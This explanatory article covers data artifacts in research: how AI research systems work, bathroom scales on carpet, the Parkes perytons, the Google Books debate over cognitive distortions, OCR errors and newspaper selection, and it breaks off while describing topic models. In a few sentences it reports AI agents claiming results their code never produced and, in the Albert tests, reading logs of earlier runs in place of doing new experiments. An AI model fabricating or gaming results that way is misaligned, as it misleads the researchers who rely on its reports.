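# Telling real findings from data artifacts in AI-generated research

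## What is a data artifact, and why does automated discovery make it harder to catch?

A data artifact is a real pattern in a dataset that comes from how people or machines collected, recorded, processed or selected the data, not from what they set out to study. Every science that relies on instruments or records has to deal with artifacts, and researchers learn the common ones in their field during training. In the last few years, AI research systems, which are software built on language models, have begun to form hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, often with nobody looking at the data in between. These systems can turn up an artifact as easily as a person can, and fewer people are in a position to notice it.

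Talia Dan-Cohen, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), did fieldwork in a Princeton laboratory where two researchers struggled for months to convince reviewers that their main finding was a result and not an artifact. She looked for a standard definition of "artifact" and found none, so she wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver, according to WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result*. Under their definition, something has to disturb the causal chain that normally runs from the object to the data, and whether the disturbance matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram. An anatomist has to disregard the sparkles because nothing in the kidney sparkles, while a doctor looks for them because they indicate that something is scattering the sound.

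A pattern is an artifact only relative to a claim. A word's rising frequency in a scanned library may be good evidence of what the library bought but poor evidence of how people spoke.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), a paper about the data that train machine-learning models, gives a more formal definition. It compares a dataset D with an ideal dataset D* drawn from the true distribution of the task. A feature f(x) of the input x is an artifact if it correlates with the label y in D but not in D*. Artifacts are hard to catch because researchers have only D, where the correlation is real.

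### Seven kilograms of carpet

Bathroom scales are an everyday example. Pendergast (2002), in *The Secret of Weight Management*, tested two dial scales and two digital ones on different floors. A 70 kg man on a dial scale reads about 70 kg on a hard floor and 77 kg on thick-pile carpet. The dial scales repeat their readings to within about 0.2 kg, so the extra 7 kg would easily pass a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, even though the man has not gained any weight. Much of the excess comes from the levers inside the scale, which move further on carpet. When Pendergast sharpened them, the excess fell to 2.6%.

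Repeating the weighing doesn't remove the carpet's effect. Suppose each reading is w + b + e, where w is the true weight, b is the constant error from the carpet and e is random scatter with standard deviation σ. Averaging n readings shrinks the scatter to σ/√n but leaves b unchanged. The ratio of b to the remaining scatter grows in proportion to √n, so the artifact becomes more statistically significant with more readings.

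Changing to another scale of the same type may not help either. In *Accuracy and consistency of weights provided by home bathroom scales*, eighteen dial scales read a 75 kg calibration weight as 73.2 kg on average, a shortfall of about eleven standard errors (P < 0.001).

The philosopher Uljana Feest attributes artifacts to false background assumptions, and the carpet is a good example. Whoever reads the dial assumes a hard floor and can't tell from the dial that the assumption is false.

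### Chance, fabrication and coding errors

People run artifacts together with several other ways of being wrong, and the differences matter because each calls for a different check.

Artifacts are most often confused with chance results. Peter Norvig's *Warning Signs in Experimental Design and Interpretation* lists reasons why a useless treatment might look effective, and it separates random luck from systematic flaws in the experiment. A lucky result tends to fade when someone repeats the study, while an artifact comes back every time the repeat has the same flaw.

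With fabrication, the reported pattern was never in the data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes AI agents (programs that plan and carry out steps by themselves) that may claim a result their own code does not produce. Comparing the report with the logs and output files can expose fabrication but not an artifact, because with an artifact the report matches the logs.

A coding error makes a program do something other than what its author intended. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of automated research, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that generated code can run without raising an error while implementing the wrong algorithm. A careful reader of the code can find that mistake, but an artifact can remain even when the code is correct.

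The line between data artifacts and coding errors is not always sharp. When the agent in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had to analyse paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of one ancestral gene, it grouped genes by the first letters of their symbols. This was easy to compute, but it put every gene starting with CD in one family. The code did what the agent intended, but the families made no biological sense, which compromised the conclusion of that round of work. This is best described as a failure of construct validity, meaning that the measure (a shared prefix) did not capture the concept it was supposed to measure (shared ancestry).

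Some authors use the term more narrowly. *RADAR* (2025), a test of how language models handle flawed tables, uses "data artifacts" to mean missing values, outliers and logical inconsistencies. These defects can cause an artifact in the broader sense, but many artifacts arise in tables with no visible defect.

### Four places where artifacts get in

Artifacts enter at four stages of research, and an analysis can pick up more than one on the way.

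1. Which material someone collects. If a library scans more scientific writing from later decades, scientific words will seem to spread through the language, which is a complaint that critics have made about Google Books.
2. How an instrument records it. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, a set of biology tasks with planted faults, include stray RNA that contaminates measurements of single cells, so that a gene can look active in cells that do not use it.
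3. How software models it. Another of their tasks involves a chemical mark that covers broad stretches of the genome. The default setting of the standard software looks for narrow peaks. It runs and returns a complete-looking result, but it chops the broad stretches into fragments and underestimates their total extent.
4. Which result someone selects for the report. Run twenty independent tests on pure noise at the usual 5% threshold, and the probability of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

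*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) calls the last of these post-hoc selection bias and compares it to training on the test data. Each of the twenty results is due to chance, but a procedure that always reports the best one will consistently present chance results as findings.

### How an AI research system works

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature in March 2026, describe The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It studies machine learning, where experiments need only a computer. The more independent of its two versions works like this:

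1. Idea. A language model writes proposals that resemble the abstract of a paper, with a problem, a method and an expected outcome. It searches databases of published work to avoid rediscovering what others have done.
2. Code. A second model writes an experimental plan and the program to carry it out, and the system runs the program at once. The data usually come from Hugging Face, a public repository, and the system can write the code that loads them. If the program crashes, the system labels the attempt "buggy" and may try to repair it.
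3. Analysis. The system saves the measurements and plots them. A model that can read images then criticises the plots, for instance for missing legends or misleading displays.
4. Choice of result. The attempts form a branching tree. A model decides which working attempts to extend, looking at performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The work passes through four rounds: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove components one at a time to see what each contributes. After each round a model picks the most promising attempt, and the next round grows from it.
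5. Write-up. A model writes the paper and revises it over several passes. An automated reviewer then scores it.

A run takes from several hours to more than fifteen. In the best-known test, Lu and colleagues still filtered the outputs themselves at each stage, without editing them, and sent three papers to a conference workshop. One scored above the average acceptance threshold. Lu and colleagues list a lack of methodological rigour among the system's common failings.

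An artifact could pass every checkpoint in this loop, because it doesn't crash the program and it produces a tidy plot. The system does repeat experiments with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the random choices in a run), which helps against chance. But the repeats use the same data, so they would reproduce any artifact in it. Selecting among results may make the problem worse, because an artifact that raises the performance figure gives its branch an advantage. Luo and colleagues examined the open-source release of this version and another system, Agent Laboratory, and found that in both, the mechanism for choosing results had access to test scores and systematically favoured high ones.

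The component models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones are now available, but the sequence of steps has changed less. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a system they built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In Albert, one model role proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. When the record grows too long, another role summarizes the old logs, and all later steps rely on that summary.

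### What the analyst used to see

Someone who does this work by hand learns a lot that never reaches the paper. They see that one column changes format halfway down the file, and they remember that eleven earlier versions of the analysis showed nothing. They may also know the place the data came from.

That last kind of knowledge mattered at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. Its records contain short radio bursts, nicknamed perytons, going back to 1998. The bursts sweep through frequencies much as a signal does after crossing interstellar space, and this resemblance had cast doubt on the first known fast radio burst, which seemed to come from outside the galaxy. In *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) noted that the 25 perytons in the literature had all occurred during office hours, mostly on weekdays, which suggested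 a human source. During three new perytons, a monitor on the site picked up emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz, a band that includes microwave ovens. Tests with the ovens running normally were inconclusive, but when the team opened the oven door before the timer had finished, three bright perytons appeared at exactly those moments. The study also found that the ovens could not have caused the original fast radio burst, so that burst was apparently not an artifact, despite closely resembling the perytons.

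The oven went unidentified for some seventeen years, so this case doesn't show that people catch artifacts reliably. Still, the bursts came during office hours, which suggested a human source, and the emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz led the team to the ovens. Neither clue was in the shape of the bursts, so a program that searches only for sweeping signals would not examine either.

Automation moves people away from such clues. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the scientist's role as shifting from executor to strategist, who sets goals and validates results. Kong and colleagues report that one system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about one every 2.3 hours. A scientist receiving papers at that rate is unlikely to open the data files.

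Agents can sometimes notice artifacts themselves. Audit agents found the gene-prefix mistake in *DiscoveryAgent*, though only afterwards. But *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on neuroscience datasets, found that they made assumptions about what the data meant without checking the raw files or their documentation. *InquiTree* (2026) inserted plausible false results into long research tasks and found that models, which had only a weak ability to spot such results in isolation, were less able to use it in the middle of the work. Huang and colleagues found that even when an agent recognises a problem, its conclusion does not always take the problem into account. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes the gap to a habit that humans need years of training to acquire and current agents do not reliably show: asking of any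 result, including a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if it were wrong.

### Archives with no answer key

Historians and literary scholars ran into much of this before AI research systems existed. From about 2010 they had scanned collections, each called a corpus, of millions of books and newspapers, and programs that could find patterns in them. Scholars call the detailed study of individual texts close reading, and the measurement of patterns across many texts by computer distant reading. No one can read the whole archive, which is why distant reading exists and also why no one can simply check its findings. Scholars usually have no answer key either, such as a list of the true themes of nineteenth-century fiction, to compare with a program's output. Those in the digital humanities have therefore spent some fifteen years arguing about which machine-found patterns to believe.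 The precedent is imperfect, since biologists can often run a new experiment while historians are limited to the texts that survive.

Computer-checked mathematics is at the other extreme. When someone writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step. The proof does not rely on samples or instruments, so data collection cannot introduce an artifact. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind.

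Rowstron and Chadha tested Albert in five simulated worlds and counted how many hidden rules it found. They had written the rules themselves, about five per world, so they knew the right answers. They still found leakage, which is information reaching an analysis that would not be available in honest use. Some agents looked for the logs of earlier runs and tried to read those instead of doing new experiments. Leakage also occurs when a model's training data contains the test answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a related problem. Agents had to use a data file to identify which gene marked a certain cell type in human tendon. After the experimenters removed the data needed to decide, all sixteen runs still chose the correct gene, so a correct answer was not evidence that an agent had used the data.

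For real archives and real measurements, researchers must rely on indirect checks. One is to compare the result with a null model, a version of the data without the claimed effect, which they make by shuffling or simulation. If a program reports that a theme rose across a century of newspapers, they can shuffle the dates and run it again. A similar rise in the shuffled data would suggest that the method produced it. The choice of null matters a lot, because shuffling the dates also breaks any link between the date and the kind of newspaper scanned. This null would therefore miss a false rise caused by a change in the kind of newspaper scanned.

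Held-out data are data that researchers set aside during the search and later use to test what they found. They work well for exposing flukes and results picked as the best of many. They don't expose the error caused by the carpet, because if every fifth weighing is held out, those weighings will also read 77 kg.

That requires an independent source, meaning data from a different process that is unlikely to share the same artifact. Another dial scale would be a poor choice. Readings on Pendergast's digital scales, which measure the bending of a small metal beam, rose by 0.3% or less on the same carpet. At Parkes, the independent source was a telescope in India that was pointed at the same patch of sky during one of the perytons and detected nothing.

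## How can a digitised archive show a trend that never happened?

Suppose a phrase occurs 20 times per million words in fiction and 10 times per million in non-fiction, and neither rate changes for fifty years. Fiction makes up 10% of the words in a scanned collection at the start of the period and 40% at the end. The phrase's rate in the whole collection is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 per million at the start and 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 at the end. A chart of the collection shows a 27% rise, although the phrase has not become more common in either fiction or non-fiction.

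The rise comes from a change in corpus composition, the mix of kinds of material in the collection. If s is the share of fiction, a the phrase's rate in fiction and b its rate in everything else, the overall rate is b + s(a − b). If a and b stay constant while s changes by Δs, the overall rate changes by Δs(a − b). As fiction's share grows, a phrase that is more common in fiction therefore rises, one that is less common in fiction falls, and one that is equally common in both (a = b) stays flat. Scanning more books reduces random scatter but doesn't remove the false trend unless it happens to correct the mix.

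### One copy of every book

The most debated corpus is Google Books. Google publishes yearly counts of how often each word and each phrase of up to five words appears in millions of scanned books, which at first came mostly from university libraries. The 2009 version covers about 5 million books and the 2012 version about 8 million. Anyone can download the counts, and researchers have used them to study individualism, gender, emotion and many other topics.

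*Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) compares the corpus to a library that holds one copy of each book. A bestseller counts no more than a monograph that few people read. Authors who write more have more influence on the counts, and the effect can be large. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in the 2012 version of the fiction data, "Lanny" is more frequent than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War.

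Their other complaint was that scientific writing takes up a growing share of the corpus through the twentieth century. They couldn't count the scientific books directly, because for copyright reasons the public files don't identify the books the counts come from. Instead, they compared the vocabularies of different decades using Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the relative frequencies of all words in two decades, and M the average of the two. The divergence is H(M) − ½(H(P) + H(Q)), where H is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits per word that an efficient code uses. The divergence runs from 0 for decades with identical word frequencies to 1 bit for decades with no words in common.

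This measure is useful here because it splits into one term per word, so a researcher can rank words by how much each contributes to the difference. A word with average frequency m, whose frequency in the first decade is r times m, contributes m × ½[r log₂ r + (2 − r) log₂(2 − r)]. A word missing from one of the decades contributes m, while the phrase that went from 11 to 14 per million contributes about 1% of its m. Both a very common word with a small shift and a rarer word with a large shift can therefore rank high.

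Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two largest contributions came from the opening and closing parentheses. Years such as 1976 and 1979 filled nineteen of the top thirty places, and "al", "percent", "model" and "data" were also on the list. Parentheses, years and "al" are typical of academic citations. Capitalised "Figure" had also overtaken plain "figure" in the 1960s. The evidence that academic writing made up a growing share of the archive is indirect, but it's hard to think of another change that would make all these citation marks more common together.

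Citations may also explain a well-known finding. Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues, who introduced the corpus in 2011, found that mentions of a given year peak soon after it and then fade, and that the fading has become faster. They inferred that people now forget the past more quickly. Later years also have higher peaks in the full English data. Pechenick and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the 2012 fiction data, at a much lower level, but without the increase in peak height. They concluded that the increase probably comes from citations in scientific texts, and that the faster fading may reflect how scientists cite old work more than how a culture remembers.

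They judged only one English data set, the 2012 version of English Fiction, to be usable without correction. The 2009 version has the same label but includes medical journals, and "patients" ranks thirteenth among its largest changes in word use between the 1950s and the 1980s. Even the 2012 version has the Lanny Budd problem.

### The surge in "cognitive distortions"

In July 2021 the journal PNAS published a much bolder claim from the same source. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues asked whether whole societies can become more depressed. Psychologists associate depression and anxiety with cognitive distortions, which are overly negative and inaccurate patterns of thinking, such as labelling oneself a loser. A panel of therapy experts drew up 241 short English phrases meant to mark such thinking, such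 as "I am a", "everyone thinks" and "will be", with longer lists for Spanish and German. The count ignores context, so "I am a lady" scores the same as "I am a loser".

For each phrase and year, Bollen and colleagues divided the number of occurrences by the number of full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, a proxy for the number of sentences. They converted each phrase's series to standard deviations from its own 1895–2019 average and took the median across phrases. In American books, this median falls for most of the twentieth century, reaches a minimum in 1978 and then climbs, faster after 1999 and again after 2007, to almost two standard deviations above nearly everything since 1900. The Spanish series turns upward in 1984. The German series peaks around both world wars and jumps in 2007. They mentioned social media and the 2007 recession as possible causes, but stressed that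 they were speculating.

They also built a null model from 10,000 sets of 241 randomly chosen phrases, with the same mix of lengths as the real list. Each random phrase had to occur in at least 100 of the 125 years. They drew the phrases in a way that favoured recent language, in case the experts' list did too. In recent decades, the distortion phrases rose well above the range of the random sets.

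Bollen and colleagues did consider the corpus's composition. They cited the work on scientific texts and argued that more technical writing should make phrases like "I am a" rarer, so it couldn't explain their rise. The reasoning is sound, but the premise that technical writing had increased came from an analysis that used the 2009 and 2012 versions of the corpus and stopped at the year 2000. Bollen and colleagues used the third version, which appeared in 2020 and runs to 2019.

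In that version of the corpus, according to *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, older books came from Google's scans in libraries, while newer ones came through agreements with publishers. The mix changed dramatically around 2000, with far more fiction and many reprints. For instance, "thou", "thy" and "thee" spike around 2016, apparently because publishers were selling new editions of old books. Three days after the PNAS article appeared, the historian Benjamin Schmidt wrote on Twitter that "everything they find is explained by Google ingesting different books".

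Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) made the objection formally that November in a letter, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*. Using a regression, they found that the more typical a word is of fiction, the more its use has risen. This is a negative control, a test on something the claimed effect could not have influenced. Schmidt had given "toes" and "hair" as examples of words typical of fiction, and if words like those rise along with the distortion phrases, a wave of depression is a poor explanation for the rise. In a second analysis, they found that the phrases' trend closely matches the trend of the individual words in them.

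Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues replied in the same journal with *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*. They dismissed the point about separate words, arguing that nobody can write "completely bad" without writing "completely" and "bad", and that both words mark distorted thinking by themselves. That may be fair for "completely bad", but it is much less convincing for "I am a".

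Bollen and colleagues gave three reasons why fiction could not explain the surge. The first was that their null model already controls for changes in composition, but it does not control for a growing share of fiction. Its random phrases match the real ones in length and favour recent language, but they are not chosen to be more common in fiction. On average, they should barely respond as fiction's share grows, much like a phrase with a = b. Phrases that are more common in fiction would rise above them, which is the result Bollen and colleagues reported. The null model is good evidence against the idea that any set of recent-sounding phrases would have shown the surge. To rule out the fiction explanation, they would have needed random phrases that are as overrepresented in fiction as the real ones and have nothing to do with mood.

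Bollen and colleagues' second reason was that the shift toward fiction had too small an effect. They agreed that their phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English overall, so a shift toward fiction makes the phrases more frequent. But they calculated that the shift would raise their frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they had observed.

Fiction's share of the corpus gives a rough check on the 16%. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021), a related study that Bollen co-wrote, estimates that this share went from about 5% up to 1975 to about 35% in recent years. If the phrases were 43% more common in fiction than in non-fiction, that change would raise their overall frequency by about 13%. However, the 43% compares fiction with English overall, which includes fiction. If "overall" means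 the recent mix, the phrases must be about 86% more common in fiction than in non-fiction, and the predicted rise becomes about 25%. So 16% is reasonable, though possibly low.

It is harder to say whether 16% is small, because the published surge is measured in standard deviations and the reply gives no percentage to compare with the 16%. If a phrase's yearly rate has a standard deviation of 8% of its mean, a 16% rise is two standard deviations, about as large as the whole surge in American books. If the standard deviation is 30% of the mean, the same rise is only about half a standard deviation. Without knowing which case is closer, a reader can't tell whether fiction explains most of the surge or only a little of it.

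The third reason was the strongest. Bollen and colleagues subtracted the counts in Google's English Fiction data from the counts in the full English data and ran the analysis again. The trend hardly changed. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that books Google labels as fiction produce the whole surge. It doesn't rule out an effect from fiction that Google failed to label, and Scheffer and colleagues concede that the remainder "cannot be considered free of fiction". The surge could also come from a change within non-fiction. If publishers supplied more memoirs and self-help books where libraries had supplied legal treatises and technical reports, "I am a" would become more common even without any novels.

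The timing also counts against a purely post-2000 explanation, because the American series starts to climb in 1978 and passes its 1910s level by 1999, before the main change in Google's supply. However, the 5% estimate for fiction runs only to 1975, so fiction's share may already have been growing. Bollen and colleagues also read the German peaks around the two wars as a sign that the phrases track distress. But wars also change what gets published. Pechenick and colleagues found that the number of English words in the corpus drops substantially during both world wars, and the books that still came out were probably not a random sample of the usual ones.

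Later work did not settle the dispute, but it weakened the case for a similar trend. Scheffer and colleagues reported that words associated with rationality had given way to words associated with intuition since about 1980, and faster since 2007. They found that the surge in intuition words was weaker in non-fiction than in English as a whole, and attributed the difference to the growing share of fiction. They found the same reversal in the *New York Times*, which has no seam around 2000 like the one in Google Books.

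*Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition* (DeDeo, 2022), a commentary on that study, repeated the newspaper test with nearly the same word lists and added three more newspapers. Rationality words again peaked around 1980 in the *New York Times*, but the shift was about 50%, compared with a factor of three in Google Books. In the *Guardian* they peaked in the 1950s, thirty years too early. In the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and the *Santa Fe New Mexican* they peaked around the 1980s and then declined only weakly. None of the four newspapers showed the acceleration after 2000 that a social media explanation requires.

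DeDeo's result concerned different words, so it does not refute the claim about cognitive distortions, but it does make the post-2000 part of any Google Books trend harder to trust. Psychologists have kept using the distortion phrases on other texts, for example in *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, but chat messages can't show how the mix of books changed. The obvious next test would be to count the 241 phrases in a corpus whose genres are known for each year.

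The two sides also disagreed about what books can show even when the mix is stable. DeDeo discusses an example from Schmidt's side. In 1993, sentences in Google Books that began with "Derrida", a French philosopher, were about half as common as sentences that began with "Depression". Yet far more people must have read that year's bestseller on antidepressants than read academic work on Derrida. So a new academic field can shift the counts even if hardly anyone reads its books. DeDeo adds that nobody has systematically measured how much this matters in Google Books.

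### Letters the software misread

Optical character recognition (OCR) software has to turn scanned pages into text before anyone can count words, and it makes mistakes. If the software correctly reads a fraction q of a word's occurrences, the measured rate is q times the true rate. If q is constant, every measured rate is too low by the same proportion, so the trend keeps its shape. But if q improves from 0.80 to 0.95 over a century because later books have cleaner print, a word whose true rate never changed will appear to rise by 19%.

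Sometimes the change is sudden. Until about 1800 English printers used the long s (ſ), which software often misreads as an f. When Pechenick and colleagues compared the first decade of the nineteenth century with the second, a fall in "fame" contributed most to the difference. Falls in strings such as "thofe" and "faid" ranked close behind, and "same" was the highest-ranked word that rose. A chart of "fame" would seem to show readers losing interest in renown, but the fall came mostly from printers no longer using the long s in "same".

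Hill and Hengchen (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis*, measured such errors in a collection of more than 180,000 eighteenth-century titles. People had also typed 2,231 of the documents by hand, so the two versions could be compared page by page. On an average page, 74% of the words in the machine-read text were correct, and the software had recovered 81% of the words in the typed text. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, averaged 0.77. The machine-read text contained 2.7 million distinct words, while the typed text contained about 765,000, and most of the extra ones were recognition errors. A fifth of the 500 most frequent words, excluding words like "the" and "of", did not match between the two versions.

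They then looked for the letters responsible and found that s was the only one that made a word significantly more likely to be misread. Several ligatures, which are letters joined in a single piece of type, had the same effect. They estimated that this put 26.9% of the running words in the collection at risk. The software's own accuracy estimates for each page were also too high.

They found no statistical relationship between publication date and accuracy, so the errors may not distort trends much within this collection. The risk of a false trend is greater in a study that extends into the nineteenth century, when the long s disappears.

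How much OCR errors matter depends on what the researcher does with the text. *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks* (van Strien, Beelen and colleagues, 2020) summarises Hill and Hengchen's tests as showing that most methods work badly when accuracy is below 70% and well when it is above 80%. Between those levels, results depend on the method. The average page of the eighteenth-century collection falls in this middle range.

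Van Strien and colleagues ran tests on some 30,000 articles, mostly from the *Sydney Morning Herald* between 1842 and 1945, which volunteers had corrected by hand. In one article, the machine's text had "Io the Editor of the Berala" for "To the Editor of the Herald". They sorted the articles into four bands by how closely the machine's text matched the corrected text. Then they ran standard language software on both versions and treated its output on the corrected text as the right answer. The score for recognising people's names fell from 0.87 in the best band to 0.63 in the worst, and the score for countries, cities and similar places fell from 0.76 to 0.54. Even a few errors in an article made the software worse at finding where sentences begin and end, because one wrong character can split a sentence in two.

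The true damage is probably worse, because the test covered only words that the team could match between the two versions. That left out the most garbled words, and in the worst band the team could match only 30%.

Suppose a historian uses this software to count how often a newspaper mentions foreign cities, and the newspaper moves to better presses halfway through the period. The better printing will raise the count. Dividing the count of places by the count of people won't remove the error, because the score for places dropped by a larger fraction than the score for people, so the ratio will probably rise too.

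The KB Lab, part of the Dutch national library, tested topic models (programs that group words by the documents they share) and document classifiers on Dutch newspapers, journals and books. It found that machine-read text did not generally compromise the results and sometimes gave better ones than clean text. However, *The impact of OCR on downstream Natural Language Processing tasks (tl;dr)*, from the British historical newspaper project Living with Machines, recommends topic models only for text that is at least 80% accurate and ideally above 90%. It also warns that the differences are hard to spot without a clean version for comparison. Neither result helps much in judging a trend, because that depends on whether the text's accuracy changed during the period.

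Dropping the worst pages can bring back the composition problem. If cheap newspapers used poor paper and worn type, a rule that drops every page below 80% will remove those newspapers.

### Which newspapers get scanned

Newspapers avoid some of the trouble with books because they carry a date and a place, and a researcher can usually tell which title a word came from. But libraries and companies don't scan them at random, and newspapers of the same year can differ as much as novels and treatises do. DeDeo compared two front pages from 1 March 1950. The *New York Times* led with exchange rates, international strategy and a corruption inquiry. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* had a religious essay on Lent, a local murder and the death of a leopard. If papers like the *Post-Gazette* are added to an archive of papers like the *Times*, public language will appear to become less technical.

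A newspaper's political allegiance can matter more than its tone. Broadstreet describes work by Sebastian Ottinger and Max Winkler on newspapers in the American South. After the biracial Populist Party threatened the Democrats in the 1892 election, racist propaganda stories became more frequent, but only in papers affiliated with the Democratic Party. An archive will show 90% of that increase if Democratic papers supply 90% of its text, but only half if they supply half. A researcher who doesn't know the papers' affiliations would report either figure as the trend in "Southern newspapers" and miss that the increase was confined to Democratic papers.

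A historian can measure how far a scanned collection differs from the press of its time by comparing it with a directory from the period that lists newspapers with their price, politics and place of publication. After matching each scanned title to its entry, the historian works out the share of cheap, Conservative, provincial and other kinds of papers in each decade, both among the scanned titles and in the whole directory. A constant difference between the two shares biases the level of a measurement, but a difference that grows or shrinks can produce a false trend. The directory is also incomplete, since it may have missed short-lived radical papers.

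The mix of material can also change within a single newspaper. DeDeo dropped "unit", "model" and "size" from the rationality words because they seemed to come largely from advertisements. Had they been kept, a newspaper that sold more advertising space would have looked more rational. DeDeo also dropped "hunch", because the text-recognition software kept detecting it where it hadn't been printed.

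Historians are also likely to study digitised newspapers more than undigitised ones, because they can search a digitised newspaper for a name in a few seconds, while searching an undigitised one may take days at a microfilm reader. If several historians reach the same conclusion from the same few digitised newspapers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An AI research system that works only with files it can download can't use undigitised newspapers at all.

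### Checking an archive before trusting a trend

Schmidt calls the first remedy "dataset due diligence". Before plotting anything, the researcher finds out which version of the corpus they have, who supplied the material for each period, when the supplier or the rules for inclusion changed, and whether a reprint carries the date of the original or of the new edition. They mark those changes on the time axis. A trend that bends at one of them is suspect until other evidence supports it.

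It is hard to check how the mix of books in Google Books has changed. Benzon (2021), a blog post, quotes Schmidt's remark that academic articles accompanied the 2009 and 2012 versions, while the 2020 one seemed "basically undocumented". The public data gives people and AI research systems phrases, years and counts, but no list of books. They can still look for signs of a changing mix by charting words or symbols unrelated to the hypothesis, such as parentheses for scientific papers, "toes" for fiction and "thee" for reprints. If the claimed trend has the same shape as one of these charts, a change in the mix is the first explanation to suspect.

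When the corpus does come with genre labels, the researcher can hold the composition fixed:

1. Divide the texts into kinds, such as fiction, science, law and biography.
2. Compute the phrase's rate within each kind for every year.
3. Choose one set of weights, for instance each kind's average share over the whole period.
4. Combine the yearly rates using those same weights throughout.

The phrase from the opening example has a rate of 11 per million at both ends of the period if fiction is weighted at 10% and non-fiction at 90%, and 14 per million at both ends if the weights are 40% and 60%. The weights change the level, but either choice removes the false rise. If a phrase rises in one kind of text and falls in another, the choice of weights can determine the direction of the overall trend, so it's better to report the kinds separately.

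The method depends on accurate labels, and it doesn't correct for changes within a category. Schmidt and two colleagues built HathiTrust+Bookworm, which Broadstreet recommends because it lets researchers filter a large library corpus by subject class and place of publication. Google's "English One Million" data set helps less. Its limit of about 6,000 books a year stops recent decades from outweighing earlier ones but doesn't keep each genre's share constant.

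A simpler option with newspapers is to use only titles published throughout the whole period. But papers that survived for a century may differ from those that failed, and a long-lived paper can also change its readership or politics.

To check whether errors in the digitised text created the trend, the researcher can draw a random sample of pages from each decade, have someone type them out, and compute the digitised text's accuracy for each decade. If accuracy is flat, the errors probably haven't created the trend. If it rises, the researcher can run the analysis on both the digitised and typed versions of the sample and see how much of the trend remains in the typed one. The samples must be large enough to contain the words being studied, so rare phrases require much more typing.

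The remaining remedy is to look for the trend in more than one corpus. Younes and Reips (2019), in *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, recommend repeating an analysis in several languages and in different corpora of the same language. They also recommend including synonyms and other inflections of the chosen words, and standardising the counts. Inflections of the same word can show opposite trends. Younes and Reips predicted that individualistic words would become more frequent in German books, but "eigen" (one's own) became rarer, while its more common forms, such as "eigenen" and "eigene", became more frequent.

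They tried the procedures on twenty religious words, including "God", "prayer" and "sermon", between 1900 and 2000. The words became rarer in American, British, German, Italian, Spanish and French books, with a correlation between frequency and year of −0.89 for American English and −0.47 for German. Scientific texts, which rarely use such words, made up a growing share of the corpus over the same century, at least in English, so the change in composition could have produced a decline like this. The English Fiction data is therefore the more useful check, and the correlation there was −0.96.

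Agreement between languages is weaker evidence than it looks when all the counts come from Google, because one change in how the company acquires books could affect every language at once. This applies to the Spanish and German surges in cognitive distortions. The fiction data exists only in English, so Bollen and colleagues could not have repeated their subtraction test for Spanish or German. A newspaper archive is closer to an independent source. Even an imperfect sample of newspapers is useful, as long as its mix did not change in the same years and in the same direction as the mix of books.

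## Do the topics a topic model finds correspond to anything real?

Single words represent ideas poorly. A chart of "evolution" before Darwin mostly tracks the word's use in mathematics, and no one phrase covers everything a historian might mean by Western Marxism. Topic models can help by grouping words that tend to occur in the same documents. They also estimate how much of each document comes from each group, and historians and literary scholars often use these estimates to chart the rise and fall of a theme. Shifts in corpus composition and misread letters distort these charts as they do word counts, and the model can add its own distortions.

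### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The most widely used topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which the computer scientist David Blei and colleagues described in 2003. Scholars in the humanities usually run it with a free program called MALLET. LDA starts from a very simple story about how documents arise:

1. There is a fixed number of topics. Each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and a topic's probabilities add up to 1.
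2. Each document has its own mixture of topics, such as 70% topic A and 30% topic B.
3. To produce each word, the author picks a topic at random according to the mixture, then picks a word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

The chance that any given word of a document is w is the sum of θₖφₖ(w) over all topics, where θₖ is topic k's share of the document and φₖ(w) is the probability of w in that topic. If a document is 70% topic A and 30% topic B, and "whale" has a probability of 2% in A and 0.1% in B, the chance that a given word is "whale" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 1.43%.

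People don't write the way a topic model assumes. The model ignores word order, so it treats "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" as the same document, as Allen and Murdock point out in *LDA Topic Modeling*. Users also delete the most common words beforehand, often including "not".

The software has only the words and must work back to the topics. MALLET does it roughly like this:

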